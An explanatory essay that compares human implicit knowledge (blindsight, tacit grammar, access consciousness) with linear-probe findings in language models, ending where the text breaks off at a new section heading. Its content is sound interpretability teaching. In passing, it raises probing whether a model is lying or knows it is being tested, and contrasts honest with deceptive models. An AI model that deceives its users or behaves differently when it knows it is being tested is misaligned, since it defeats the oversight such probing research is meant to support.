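# Implicit and explicit knowledge in people as a guide to reading probe results in language models

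## What a probe result is, and what it means to know without being able to say

Implicit knowledge is what people show in their behavior but cannot report knowing. Explicit knowledge is what they know they have and can state. Psychologists have studied implicit knowledge since the 1960s, mostly in patients with brain damage but also in healthy people. In the 2020s researchers began to report something similar in language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. They trained small classifiers, called probes, on the numbers a model computes while it processes text, and found that a probe can often pick out the right answer to a question that the model gets wrong. Many of them concluded that the model knows the answer and does not say it. Psychologists argued for decades about when such a conclusion is justified for people, and some of the checks they developed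 are also useful for probes.

The best-known human case is blindsight. In 1974 Lawrence Weiskrantz and colleagues published tests of DB, a man with damage to the primary visual cortex who said he saw nothing in part of his visual field. They flashed lights in that part and asked him to guess their positions. *Visual perception from the perspective of a representational, non-reductionistic, level-dependent account* (Overgaard and Mogensen, 2014) reports that DB's eye movements matched the positions only weakly, but that he matched them very clearly when he reached out with a finger, especially for larger lights. *Phenomenal consciousness* (Humphrey, 2025) reports that DB was as surprised as anyone.

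*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) reports an example of this gap in Gemma 2 9B, a small language model from Google. The researchers asked it which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus from Volvo Buses that shares the name B58 with a BMW engine. The model gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" 0.012. In 1,000 sampled answers, "Volvo Buses" never came up, though plain "Volvo" did. A probe that scored the same candidate answers using the model's internal numbers ranked "Volvo Buses" first and "Volvo" second, ahead of every wrong candidate.

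DB pointed with his own finger, whereas the correct ranking of bus makers came from the probe, a separate classifier that the researchers had built. They had also added "Volvo Buses" to the list by hand, so the probe only had to score the right answer, not generate it.

### From text to logits

A language model cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of models, describe two parts in each layer. The attention part mostly carries information from one position in the text to another. The second part, a small network called an MLP, works on each position separately and often seems to be where the model retrieves facts. Each part adds its output to the list it received:

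h(new) = h(old) + attention output + MLP output

A hidden state is the list of numbers at one layer for one position. *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) examined Qwen 2.5 7B, an Alibaba model with 28 layers and hidden states of 3,584 numbers each. A question of 50 tokens therefore produces 1,400 hidden states. Each layer adds to the numbers it receives instead of starting a new list, so information can remain there long after it stops being useful to the model.

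After the last layer, the model compares the final hidden state with every token in its vocabulary and gives each token a raw score, called a logit. It converts the logits into probabilities and picks either the most likely token or one drawn at random according to the probabilities. It then adds that token to the text and repeats the process.

When the only possible answers are YES and NO, the model answers YES if the margin, the YES logit minus the NO logit, is positive, and NO if it is negative. The last step reduces thousands of numbers to this one, and only its sign affects the answer. It is therefore unsurprising that hidden states contain more information than the answer shows. The interesting cases are those where the lost information is the correct answer to the question.

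### Linear probes and interventions

A linear probe takes a hidden state h and computes

p = σ(w·h + b)

Here w is a list of weights, one for each number in h. The probe multiplies each number by its weight, adds up the products and adds a constant b. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts the total to a value between 0 and 1, and the result p is the probe's estimate of the probability that the property is present. Training adjusts w and b until p is close to the labels on a set of examples, which come from people or a database. Researchers then score the probe on examples it did not train on. If it does well, the property is decodable from the hidden states.

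*LUMOS* (2026) follows a protocol typical of current work. For each question, the researchers make one example with a correct answer and one with an incorrect answer, which they take from the model's own mistakes where possible. They run both examples through the model and record the last token's hidden state at every layer. They then train a separate probe for each layer, keep the one that does best on a development set, and apply it to test questions.

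A probe shows what somebody can read from a hidden state. Whether the model itself makes any use of it is another matter, and Barez and colleagues point out that a probe may be picking up leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer consults. To find out, researchers change the hidden state and see whether the output changes, which is what they call an intervention. One way is to remove the information. They subtract from h whatever part of it lies along the probe's weights:

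h′ = h − ((h·w) / ‖w‖²) w

The new state h′ always gives w·h′ = 0, so the probe now returns the same p for every text. If the model's answers get worse, the removed information probably mattered, provided the removal did not also damage something else. If the answers stay the same, the result shows little, since the model may hold a second copy elsewhere. Researchers can also add a multiple of w to the state to push the output in one direction. Or they can run the model on one text that has the property and one that lacks it, and replace the second run's component along w with the first run's. If the second answer then shifts towards the property, that is evidence that the model can use the transferred component.

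### Direct and indirect tests

For most of the field's history, researchers studying people had no access to anything like a hidden state, so they compared tests. A dissociation occurs when one test shows knowledge and another test of the same knowledge shows less or none. *Access to consciousness* (Schacter, McAndrews and Moscovitch, 1988) describes a form of dissociation that recurs across many kinds of brain damage. A patient does very badly on a task that uses the impaired function directly, but does well, sometimes as well as a healthy person, on a task that uses it indirectly.

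In a direct test, the experimenter asks people for the information itself, such as which words were on a list. In an indirect test, the experimenter looks for an effect of that information on another task. For example, the experimenter might show people the letters TAB and ask for the first word that comes to mind, to see whether those who read TABLE on the list give it more often than those who didn't.

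By this definition, DB's pointing was a direct test, because "Where was the light?" is a question about the light. It differs from "Did you see a light?" mainly in that the experimenters told him to guess. Blindsight research also uses indirect tests. *Blindsight revisited* (Weiskrantz, 1996) describes experiments in which a flash in the blind region slowed a patient's response to a flash he could see, and others that measured the pupil.

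*Best research practices for using the Implicit Association Test* notes that some psychologists use "implicit" and "explicit" to describe tests, while others use them to describe the mental processes behind the scores. The type of test does not determine the type of process, since a person may use conscious memory on an indirect test, and unconscious processes can contribute to a score on a direct one. "Direct" and "indirect" are less ambiguous because they describe only what the experimenter asked.

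### Sensitivity and threshold

Two tests can also disagree simply because one requires stronger evidence. Someone listening for a faint tone may say "yes" at the slightest hint or only when certain, with the same hearing in both cases. The threshold, which psychologists call the response criterion, is the strength of evidence at which the subject or model switches its answer. Sensitivity is how well a measure separates two kinds of case, whatever the threshold.

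The usual measure of a probe's sensitivity is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC or AUROC). It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The Volvo question is a small example. Its list held two correct answers and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. The model's own probabilities ranked the correct answer higher in three pairs, and the probe did so in all eight. Gekhman and colleagues compute the fraction of correctly ranked pairs separately for each question, while an AUC normally pools cases from many questions, but the idea is much the same.

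Only the order of the scores counts. The probe ranked the six candidates perfectly, but that doesn't show where to set a threshold. Its highest score was 0.465, for "Volvo Buses", so a threshold of 0.5 would have rejected all six, including the right ones.

Psychologists more often use d′, the distance between the average scores of the two kinds of case, measured in standard deviations. If both sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width, AUC = Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A d′ of 0 then gives an AUC of 0.5, and a d′ of 1.72 gives about 0.89.

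A threshold can be badly misleading. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) gave a very small Qwen model (0.6 billion parameters) 1,200 conclusions and asked whether each followed from its premises. Half did, and a single change of meaning made each of the others invalid. The model answered YES every time, so it scored 50%. A probe on its hidden states separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.96, even when tested on logical structures absent from the probe's training data.

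Most of what the probe found was also present in the model's output scores, so this is a less striking case of unexpressed knowledge than it appears. Villuri and colleagues checked the margin between the YES and NO logits, which requires no probe, and it reached an AUC of 0.89. The margin was usually higher for valid conclusions, but it was always above zero, so a badly placed threshold kept the difference out of the model's answers.

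### A family of dissociations

Implicit memory, tip-of-the-tongue states and feelings of knowing are all related to blindsight. In implicit memory, a past experience changes how people perform a task even though they do not recollect it. Patients with severe amnesia can show it at full strength. In a tip-of-the-tongue state, a person is sure they know a word but cannot produce it. This is nearly the reverse of blindsight, where the patient produces the answer but is sure of not knowing it. A feeling of knowing is a person's judgement, after failing to recall something, that they would recognise the answer if they saw it.

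*Implicit knowledge* (Schacter, 1992) brings together many such dissociations. Besides blindsight and amnesia, it covers prosopagnosia, the inability to recognise familiar faces. One patient looked at a face he could not identify while an experimenter read out names, and his skin conductance, a measure of slight sweating, rose most at the correct name. A woman who could not judge the width of objects still opened her hand to the right width when she reached for them. Some patients with aphasia fail tests of what words mean, yet the meaning of one word affects how they process the next. Healthy people show a version of this too. They identify the word "table" faster after "chair" has flashed too briefly for them to notice.

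The skin conductance result is the closest of these to a probe, because the patient did nothing with the information and the experimenter got it from an instrument. But the patient's nervous system produced a difference between the right name and the wrong ones that anyone could read off a dial, whereas a probe has to be trained on labelled examples to find which combination of several thousand numbers to use.

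Schacter weighed two kinds of explanation. The first is that a single system underlies all conscious seeing, knowing and remembering, and damage can cut it off from one source of information that still works. This fits the fact that patients lose awareness in only one domain, but it requires a consciousness module for which he found little evidence. The second is that each dissociation has its own cause, which he thought the size of the spared ability could help identify. Amnesic patients often perform normally on indirect tests, which suggests a separate, undamaged memory system. Patients with blindsight or prosopagnosia usually perform below normal, and a single damaged system may be enough to explain their results. He cited a simulation by Wallace and Farah, who "lesioned" an artificial neural network for recognising faces and found that it kept some ability on tasks like those that reveal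 implicit knowledge in patients. A dissociation can therefore occur without an intact hidden store, because a damaged system may keep enough information to pass an easy test but not a hard one.

He also noticed that researchers were using the same test for opposite purposes. In blindsight studies, a correct forced choice by a patient who claims to be guessing counts as implicit knowledge. In studies of subliminal perception, some researchers take the same performance as proof that the subject consciously saw the stimulus. Whether a dissociation exists then depends on which test is taken to measure the subject's awareness. The same choice arises with language models, because "what the model says" can mean its free text, a forced YES or NO, or the logits behind them.

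### The inference from a probe result to knowledge

Basu and colleagues use probe results to argue that a language model can know more than its output shows. They tested Qwen 2.5 7B on 400 patient cases, 144 of which contained a medical hazard, and the model flagged 65 of the 144, or 45%. Probes on its hidden states told hazardous cases from benign ones with an AUROC of 98.2%. The paper subtracts 45 from 98.2 and reports a gap of 53 percentage points between "internal knowledge and output behaviour". But the two figures are on different scales, because 45% is a hit rate at one threshold, while AUROC measures how well the probes rank hazardous cases above benign ones across all thresholds. Calling the probe result "knowledge" also assumes that the model knows whatever a probe can decode from its hidden states.

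Claims of this kind are now common. *Structured but Silent* (2026) cites several that concern facts and errors, and extends the comparison between probe and answer to a model's classification of the capabilities that a user's request calls for. The reasoning behind them is usually this: a probe finds X in the hidden states, the model's behaviour does not show X, so the model knows X. Both premises can be true and the conclusion false, and several questions lie in between:

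1. What does "the model knows X" claim beyond the fact that X is decodable?
2. Does the information come from the model, or did the probe learn it from the labels or pick it up from the wording of the text?
3. Is the information missing from the answer, or is it there and on the wrong side of a threshold? Critics put this question to blindsight research early on.
4. Does the probe still come out ahead when researchers give the model's output the same candidates and the same measure?
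5. Does the information affect anything the model does? Implicit memory is the human precedent, and interventions are the tool.
6. Would a hint bring the answer out, as it can in a tip-of-the-tongue state?
7. Can the model tell which answers it has, as people partly can when they report a feeling of knowing?
8. What happens to all of this when X is a fact about the model's own situation, for instance that its statement is a lie or that somebody is testing it?

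## Deciding what "the model knows it" is supposed to mean

Suppose a probe recovers "Paris" from a model's hidden states whenever a text mentions the Eiffel Tower. Someone who concludes that the model knows where the tower is could mean several things, some much harder to establish than others. The table lists these meanings from weakest to strongest.

| Claim | For the Eiffel Tower | What would support it |
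|---|---|---|
| The information is present | Some program, however complicated, can work out "Paris" from the hidden states | Any successful decoder |
| It is in an easily read form | A linear probe recovers "Paris" | Probe accuracy on landmarks that were not in its training data |
| It affects behavior | Swapping the "Paris" part of a hidden state for "Rome" changes what the model writes about the tower | An intervention |
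| It is available to many tasks and to inference | The model uses the location to name the nearest river, choose a currency for the ticket and plan a day's route | Tasks that depend on the fact without asking for it |
| The model can report it | When someone asks where the tower is, the model answers "Paris" | A direct test |
| The model knows that it has it | The model predicts that it can answer, and makes no such prediction for towers it cannot place | A comparison of its predictions with its answers |

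The weakest claim is nearly empty. The question "What is 17 × 23?" contains everything needed to work out 391, so a powerful enough decoder could extract the answer from a model's record of the question even if the model cannot multiply. The other claims are only roughly ordered. A model that has memorised the sentence "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" can report the fact but may be unable to do anything else with it, while patients with blindsight act on information they deny having.

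A successful linear probe shows that a model contains the information in an easily read form. People who say that a friend knows where the Eiffel Tower is usually mean that she could tell a visitor, and that she would book a hotel in Paris if she wanted to see it. Most of the philosophical work on implicit knowledge concerns the difference between containing information and being able to report it and act on it.

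### Two meanings of "explicit"

Some of the confusion comes from the word "explicit". Neuroscientists and machine learning researchers often call information explicit when a linear classifier can read it. For example, the light that reaches the eye contains enough information to tell a cup from a dog, but a weighted sum of neurons' activity can separate the two only in later visual areas, so researchers call the object's identity explicit there. Psychologists call knowledge explicit when the person can report it. When Gemma was asked who made the Volvo B58, a probe on its hidden states ranked the right answer at the top, but the model mostly answered "BMW". The maker was therefore explicit in something like the first sense and implicit in the second.

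In 1990, the cognitive scientist David Kirsh proposed defining explicitness by how much computation a particular creature needs to extract a piece of information from a representation. The less it needs, the more explicit the information is. The numeral "5", the fifth root of 3,125 and the seventeenth root of 762,939,453,125 all represent the same number, but most people can read off only the first. Explicitness also depends on the creature, since someone who has memorised the powers of five can retrieve the other two almost as fast.

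Kirsh also thought that psychologists tie explicit knowledge too closely to words. A dancer can show a step that she can't describe, and some people can remember a telephone number only when they're holding the phone. Putting something into words also doesn't make it easy to understand. "Police police police police police" is a grammatical sentence about officers who are under police supervision, but most readers need a while to see that.

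Interpreting a probe result requires deciding whether to count the probe's computation or only the model's. The model's later layers compute weighted sums much as a linear probe does, so if a linear probe can decode some information, that is a reason to think the later layers could also extract it with little computation. They do so only if training has given them suitable weights.

Whether a model can use information also depends on where the information appears. Information flows only from earlier layers to later ones and from earlier positions in the text to later ones. If "Paris" first becomes decodable after layer 25 of 28, only the last three layers can use it in that form, at that position or any later one, until the model writes the word and receives it back as input. A probe can therefore be accurate even when the model has almost no opportunity to use the information.

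### Beliefs and the states behind them

Philosophers faced a similar problem about grammar in the 1970s. English speakers can tell that a sentence is ungrammatical without being able to state the rule it breaks. Stich (1978), in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, argued that even if their minds store the rule, they do not believe it. He used "subdoxastic" for psychological states that help produce beliefs but are not beliefs themselves.

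He gave two more examples. The vision researcher Béla Julesz showed people a pattern of random dots, one copy to each eye, with a section of one copy shifted sideways. They saw that section float in front of the rest or behind it. Their visual systems must have measured the shift, but they could report only the apparent depth. In the other experiment, E. H. Hess showed men two nearly identical photographs of the same face, one retouched to enlarge the pupils. The men found the retouched face more attractive and couldn't say why.

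Stich thought that two things separate such states from beliefs. One is access, meaning that ordinary, cooperative adults who believe something will generally say so when asked. The pupil experiment is an awkward case because some of the men might have noticed the pupils if Hess had drawn their attention to them. Stich answered that this would have led the men to form a new belief rather than reveal one they already had.

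The other is inference. Beliefs are "inferentially promiscuous", meaning that almost any belief can lead to almost any other, given suitable additional beliefs. Suppose you come to believe that if a certain rule r belongs to your grammar, then Chomsky is seriously mistaken. If you also believe r, you will probably conclude that he is mistaken. If r is only stored in the part of your mind that processes language, you won't draw that conclusion, because your reasoning never combines the stored rule with the new belief.

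The Chomsky example is easy to turn into a test for a language model. A researcher could write "If the Eiffel Tower is in the same city as the Louvre, answer 7; otherwise answer 4", without asking where either one is. A model that can only complete the phrase "The Eiffel Tower is in" will fail. The test is harder to design for a fact the model doesn't state, because a conditional that mentions the right answer may also prompt the model with it.

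Stich made an exception for the repressed beliefs that psychoanalysts describe. He was willing to still call a state a belief if some mechanism actively blocks the usual route from belief to report. This could matter for models that developers have trained to withhold certain facts. If disabling the refusal also brings back the answer, the case resembles a blocked belief. The grammar example is a better comparison when the information never had a route to the model's answers.

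Not everyone wanted the distinction. Gilbert Harman argued that perception involves inference starting from the stimulation of the retina, and that only beliefs take part in inference, so retinal stimulations are beliefs too. Stich was ready to accept that inference might start there, but denied that only beliefs take part in it. He pointed out that if Harman's usage caught on, psychologists would need a new word for the states people now call beliefs, because those states behave differently from the rest. Calling everything decodable "knowledge" would likewise create a need for a new word for what people now call knowledge.

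A person can also have access to a belief without drawing inferences from it. A blog post with the same title as Stich's paper, *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, describes a hypothetical person who is disposed to judge that a grammatical principle is true, and who believes that if it is true, Chomsky is mistaken, but who isn't disposed to conclude that Chomsky is mistaken. A model that states a fact on request and then fails to use it in a longer problem would be in much the same position. Which criterion to use depends on the purpose. Access matters more for getting an answer out of the model, and inference matters more for predicting what it will do on a task that doesn't mention the fact.

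Gareth Evans, a philosopher who wrote on tacit knowledge in the early 1980s, used an example about poison to show why inference matters to belief. A rat that has learned to avoid a poisonous food has a disposition that serves one purpose. A man who believes the food is poisonous may avoid it, warn his children, or serve it to an enemy, depending on what else he believes and wants. By this standard, one changed output after an intervention on a model is weak evidence of belief, because a disposition like the rat's would also produce it.

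### One cause behind many answers

Evans thought that tacit knowledge of a rule could be real, and he explained what would make it so. He imagined a language with ten names and ten predicates, which combine into 100 sentences. One speaker might have learned the meaning of each sentence separately, and so have 100 dispositions. Another might have one state for each name and one for each predicate, 20 in all. Both understand every sentence, so no test of understanding will tell them apart, but the effects of damage could. If the second speaker lost the state for one name, they would stop understanding all ten sentences that contain it, while the first speaker would lose sentences one at a time.

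Martin Davies developed this idea and asked in 1990 whether neural networks could have tacit knowledge. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, sets out his three conditions with a toy network that completes sentences about landmarks:

- **Semantic description.** The inputs and outputs stand for something. Here they are about landmarks and cities.
- **Causal systematicity.** Where several inputs lead to outputs on the same pattern, one component in the network is responsible for all of them. Everything the network gets right about the Eiffel Tower's location should depend on a single component, and everything about the Brandenburg Gate's location on another.
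- **Syntactic structure.** The inputs of one kind share some physical property that brings the right component into play.

A network that memorised each sentence about the Eiffel Tower separately could give exactly the same answers as one that uses a shared component for all of them, but it would not be causally systematic. This difference also gives Davies a reply to Quine, who asked how anyone could tell which rules guide a speaker when many sets of rules fit the speaker's behaviour. Intervening on the shared component should change all the answers together, whereas a local change in the memorising network should affect only one.

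Davies himself denied that networks with distributed representations could qualify. In such a network, a word corresponds to a pattern of activity over many units, and the pattern changes with context, so the pattern for "coffee" in "drinking coffee" need not match the one in "a cup of coffee". If the inputs for a word share no property, nothing guarantees that one component handles them all.

Budding replies that the last condition is too strict. Language models turn input words with similar meanings into similar lists of numbers, called embeddings. Inputs about the same thing therefore start close together, which Budding thinks is enough for the model to process them similarly.

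This reply needs some correction. Millière (2024) explains in *Language Models as Models of Language* that older word-embedding models gave each word one fixed list of numbers, and that representing meaning in context required networks with many layers. The first step of a modern language model still works like the older models, so "coffee" enters with the same numbers in both phrases. For repeated words, then, the inputs share an identical property, and Davies's objection fails even on his own strict condition. Paraphrases are harder because they may share no important words, as with "the Eiffel Tower" and "the iron landmark that opened for the 1889 World's Fair", and the model has to connect them in its later layers, if it does so at all.

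Budding's evidence that it does comes from Kevin Meng and colleagues, who edited facts in GPT-J, an early language model, in 2022. They first damaged the model's internal activity until it stopped giving the right answer, then restored pieces one at a time to see which brought the answer back. The MLPs in the middle layers were important. They then changed the weights of one MLP so that "Eiffel Tower" led to "Rome". The model also gave the new location in response to paraphrases, and its answers about unrelated things mostly stayed the same. After an edit that moved the tower to Berlin, the model wrote that one passes the Brandenburg Gate on the way there. This last result is the most interesting because it follows from the new location rather than rewording it.

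Budding calls the evidence preliminary and cautions that some edits fail to carry over to paraphrases or also change other facts, that a fact may be spread over several layers, and that one unit often serves unrelated purposes. Peter Hase and colleagues also found in 2023 that edits at other locations worked about as well as edits at the locations Meng's tracing had picked out. A successful edit therefore shows that researchers can override the model's answers from a certain location, but not that the original fact was stored there. Stronger evidence for Davies's condition would be that disabling a component makes the model lose its answers about the tower's location, however the question is worded, while keeping its other answers.

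Even if Budding is right, the result is modest. She deliberately leaves open whether tacit knowledge in Davies's sense counts as knowledge, since people can have tacit grammatical rules without the concepts to state them, and they use those rules only when they deal with language. Stich would have called such states subdoxastic. But Davies's condition requires more than a probe result or a single successful intervention, because one cause has to explain a whole family of answers.

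### In the system and available to it

The developmental psychologist Annette Karmiloff-Smith used the term "representational redescription" for a process by which knowledge might move from a narrow use to a wider one. She distinguished information *in* a child's mind from knowledge available *to* it. In one of her examples, a child learning a piano piece can at first only play it through from the start, but can later begin in the middle or work parts of it into something new. *Cognizers' Innards and Connectionist Nets*, a commentary on her work, summarises the process. Children first build procedures that let them succeed at a task. After succeeding, they recode what they have in a more analytic format, and later recode it again, so that they end up with several versions and can use whichever suits the task.

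She did not think that the neural networks of her day redescribed their knowledge. In *Taking Development Seriously*, a collection in her honour, James McClelland recalls her view that his models had captured the knowledge but not its redescription, which she cared about more. A probe doesn't redescribe anything for the model either. It gives the researcher the label "Paris", but the model is no better able to use the information than before.

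Carassa and Tirassa objected that Karmiloff-Smith's theory is about how a system uses its knowledge, not how it represents it. If so, knowledge can become usable for more tasks without changing format. The same hidden state might serve one task early in training and twenty later, because more of the network has learned to read it, and a probe on that state could score the same both times.

Ned Block (1995), in *On a confusion about a function of consciousness*, counts a state as access-conscious if its content is ready for use as a premise in reasoning and for the rational control of action and speech. He treats speech as the least important of these and not strictly necessary, because he wanted to include chimpanzees, but it is often the best practical guide to whether a state meets the definition. He separates access consciousness from phenomenal consciousness, or experience itself, which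 claims about probes needn't involve.

On this account, a blindsight patient's correct guess does not count as access. When he is told to choose between an X and an O, he picks the X, and the information has influenced his choice. But he can't reason from it until he hears his own guess and believes it, and by then he is in a different state. Block contrasts him with an imaginary "superblindsighter", who has learned to prompt himself. The superblindsighter has no visual experience of the X either, but the thought that there is an X simply comes to him, and he can use it like any other thought. As far as Block knew, no such patient existed.

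A model resembles the ordinary blindsight patient if it gives the right answer only when a researcher supplies two candidates and forces a choice. It is closer to the superblindsighter if it uses the information without such help in a task that happens to need it. A model that writes out its reasoning is like the patient who hears his own guess, because once "Paris" is in the text, every later step can draw on it. To find out whether the information was available beforehand, a researcher has to test the model before it writes the word.

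Block acknowledges that the boundary is partly a choice. He writes that access comes in many degrees and kinds, and he excluded forced-choice guesses because his argument required a notion of access that left them out. Others can count those guesses as access, provided they don't also claim everything the word usually implies.

### Representing a fact as something one knows

So far the information has been "Paris", or perhaps "the Eiffel Tower is in Paris". Knowing that one knows it also involves representing the attitude (knowing, as opposed to imagining or doubting) and the one who has it. In *When knowledge is unconscious because of conscious knowledge and vice versa*, Dienes and Perner treat these as separate steps, each of which can be explicit or implicit.

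Their test is whether something in the representation varies with the content in question. When a bee dances, the angle of the dance varies with the location of the nectar, so the dance represents the location explicitly. Nothing in the dance varies with whether it is about nectar or something else, so it represents that only implicitly. They apply the same test to a person who sees the word "butter":

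1. The mind represents only the property of meaning butter. This may be all that happens when the word flashes by too fast to notice, and it is enough to make "butter" the first dairy product that comes to mind.
2. It represents that the word in front of the person means butter.
3. It represents this as a fact, as opposed to a supposition or something that used to be true.
4. It represents that the person sees it: "I see that the word in front of me means butter."

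Dienes and Perner hold that knowledge is conscious only if it reaches the last step. Following the philosopher David Rosenthal, they add that the person must not have worked out their own state through an inference they are aware of. For example, a blindsight patient may reason that he must be seeing something because the experimenter keeps telling him he's right. His conclusion is correct, but his seeing remains unconscious.

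A probe that decodes "Paris" near "Eiffel Tower" may have found only the first step. Suppose a user describes a novel in which the tower stands in Rome, or mentions a cousin who believes it does. A model that keeps track of the conversation has to distinguish where the tower is, where it is in the novel and where the cousin thinks it is. To find out which of these a probe is reading, researchers have to test it on texts where they differ. A probe trained on plain true statements will give the same answer for all three.

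Rosenthal's condition has a counterpart in language models too. A model may say that it knows the capital of France on the grounds that large language models generally know such things. This claim could be true and well founded without showing whether the model can detect the information in itself.

Dienes and Perner also say that a state is a representation only if one process has the function of making it correspond to the world and another process, the consumer, relies on that correspondence to do its job. In the honeybee dance, the consumers are the other bees. A probe cannot be the consumer, because the model runs without it, so the consumer must be somewhere in the model. Even a representation with a consumer may not be knowledge. Smith (1999), in *Representation and knowledge are not the same thing*, objected that Dienes and Perner had conflated two accounts of knowledge and missed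 its connection with true reasoning. Few philosophers would say that a state counts as knowledge if it matches the facts only by luck.

### Standards for belief in a language model

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) offers criteria designed for models from the start. The criteria are for belief, which is in one way easier to establish than knowledge, since beliefs can be false.

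They begin with the reason for looking inside a model at all. With people, an experimenter can pay for honest answers. Under one scheme, a person who gives a statement probability x receives 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if it turns out true and 1 − x² dollars if it turns out false. If their real degree of belief is p, they can expect

p(1 − (1 − x)²) + (1 − p)(1 − x²) = 1 − p(1 − p) − (x − p)²

Only the last term depends on x, and it costs them nothing when x = p, so honesty pays best. A language model can't receive the money, and it is unclear whether it would care about it. Herrmann and Levinstein added that models did no long-term planning, so their behavior was too limited to reveal their beliefs. That part of the argument is out of date, because models now work as agents on tasks that take people days, which gives researchers much more behavior to interpret. Researchers also have far better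 access to a model's hidden states than to anybody's brain.

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria, all of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree: use, uniformity, coherence and accuracy.

*Use* means that the model relies on the representation as one relies on a belief when deciding what to write. In their example, a model advises somebody going out in the rain whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. A researcher pushes the hidden state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false. If the model now recommends the newspaper, it was probably using that state as a belief. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark ran a simpler version in 2023. They asked a model whether statements were true or false, swapped what looked like the "true" and "false" parts of its hidden states, and checked whether the probabilities of the words "True" and "False" changed accordingly.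 A direction that meant only "answer True" could pass this test, but there is no reason to expect it to affect the choice between an umbrella and a newspaper.

It is generally hard to test whether a model uses a representation, because belief doesn't determine behavior on its own. An honest model and a deceptive one would both do better with true beliefs, but they would write very different things. Testing is simpler for grammar, where changing the representation of "people" from plural to singular should make the model predict "is" where it used to predict "are".

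*Uniformity* means that the same decoder works across subjects, so that a probe trained on cities also works on numbers or job candidates. Marks and Tegmark found cases where it failed even between closely related statements, because the direction for truth seemed to differ between positive and negative sentences about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein regard this as weak evidence against uniformity, and say that better measurement methods might restore it. They say the criterion is meant to make the representation useful to the people measuring it. Nobody requires a person's beliefs about cities and about numbers to share one code in the brain. A model that fails this criterion may still track the truth piecemeal, but researchers can't assume that a probe trained on one subject will work on another.

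*Coherence* means that the decoded beliefs fit together. A probe that gives "Paris is in France" a high score should give "Paris is not in France" a low one, score rewordings alike, and handle combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author" consistently. Researchers can check this without knowing the answers. For example, the number of stars in the Milky Way must be odd or even, though nobody knows which. Collin Burns and colleagues used the idea in 2022 to train a probe without labels, essentially by requiring the probabilities of a statement and its negation to add up to one. But other things besides truth are coherent, such as what would be true in some other possible world and, roughly, what most Westerners believe.

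*Accuracy* means that the decoded beliefs are mostly true on questions the model ought to get right. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this with interpreting a speaker of an unknown language. The interpreter starts with simple topics, such as whether it is raining, rather than monetary policy, and assumes that the speaker is usually right about them. Their main reason for the criterion is that true beliefs should help to explain why the model performs so well.

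That reason is a problem for anyone who claims that a model knows something it doesn't say. When Gemma wrongly answers "BMW", there is no success for a true belief to explain. The researcher has to show that the probe is credible on questions the model answers correctly, then argue that it still measures the same thing on questions the model gets wrong.

High accuracy on the first kind of question may not be enough for that. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell reported in 2023 that their probes could tell true statements from false ones, but their data included sentences like "Paris is the capital of France" and no negations like "Paris is not the capital of France". When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences in earlier work, accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even when the probes had trained on some other negations. The probes had learned something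 that correlated with truth in simple sentences but not in negated ones. The model may well have had true beliefs about Paris in a form that those probes had not learned to detect.

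## Checking that the information comes from the model and not from the probe or the text

A high score doesn't show what a probe has learned. Azaria and Mitchell's probes, for example, did well until they were tested on negated sentences. When a probe recovers "Paris" from a text about the Eiffel Tower, the model may have retrieved the city. But the probe may also have learned from its training labels that "Eiffel Tower" goes with "Paris", or it may be responding to the word "Seine" earlier in the text. Researchers have several controls for distinguishing these possibilities, and different controls rule out different ones.

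### Why "the hidden state contains X" says very little

A model computes its hidden states from the text, using weights that stay fixed. According to a theorem known as the data-processing inequality, such a computation can't add information about anything else. If S is the text, h(S) a hidden state and X the property of interest, then

I(X; h(S)) ≤ I(X; S)

Here I is mutual information, which is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another for an observer with unlimited computing power. A hidden state therefore never holds more information about X than the text does.

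Using BERT, an early language model, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) argued in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that a model's representation of a sentence in practice contains as much information about its linguistic structure as the sentence itself. Two different sentences almost never produce exactly the same numbers in the model, so a powerful enough decoder could reconstruct the sentence from those numbers and then analyze it. The same argument applies to an untrained network.

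The same is true of facts. Measured by mutual information, the words "Eiffel Tower" contain the information "Paris" before any model has processed them, even though they don't mention the city. This is because mutual information doesn't depend on how much an observer has to know to interpret the text. Each landmark stands in one city, so someone with a complete list of landmarks and their cities could get the city from the name alone.

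Pimentel and colleagues concluded that the best probe for measuring mutual information is the most powerful one available. They also saw that a perfect probe would then reveal something about language but nothing about the model, and they urged researchers to study how easy the information is to extract.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, had proposed a way to do that a few months earlier. They imagine an observer who may use only predictors from some family V, for example linear probes. The observer gives each possible value of X a probability and pays a penalty of −log p, where p is the probability given to the true value. H_V(X) is the lowest average penalty the observer can achieve without the hidden state, and H_V(X | h) is the lowest with it. The difference is the V-information:

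I_V(h → X) = H_V(X) − H_V(X | h)

If X is YES or NO equally often, an observer without the hidden state can do no better than give each answer a probability of 0.5, for a log loss of 1 bit. If the best linear probe always gives the right answer a probability of 0.9, the loss falls to 0.15 bits. The hidden state then holds 0.85 bits of information about X that a linear probe can use.

When V includes every possible function, V-information equals mutual information. With a narrower V, computation can create usable information. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. An observer with unlimited computing power can learn as much from the encrypted version as from the decrypted one, but anyone else would find the decrypted one more useful. A language model may do something similar when it turns a roundabout description of the Eiffel Tower into a state from which a linear probe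 can read "Paris". To show that it does, researchers have to compare the probe's results with what a simple classifier can get from the text alone, or from an untrained network.

### New topics and new structures

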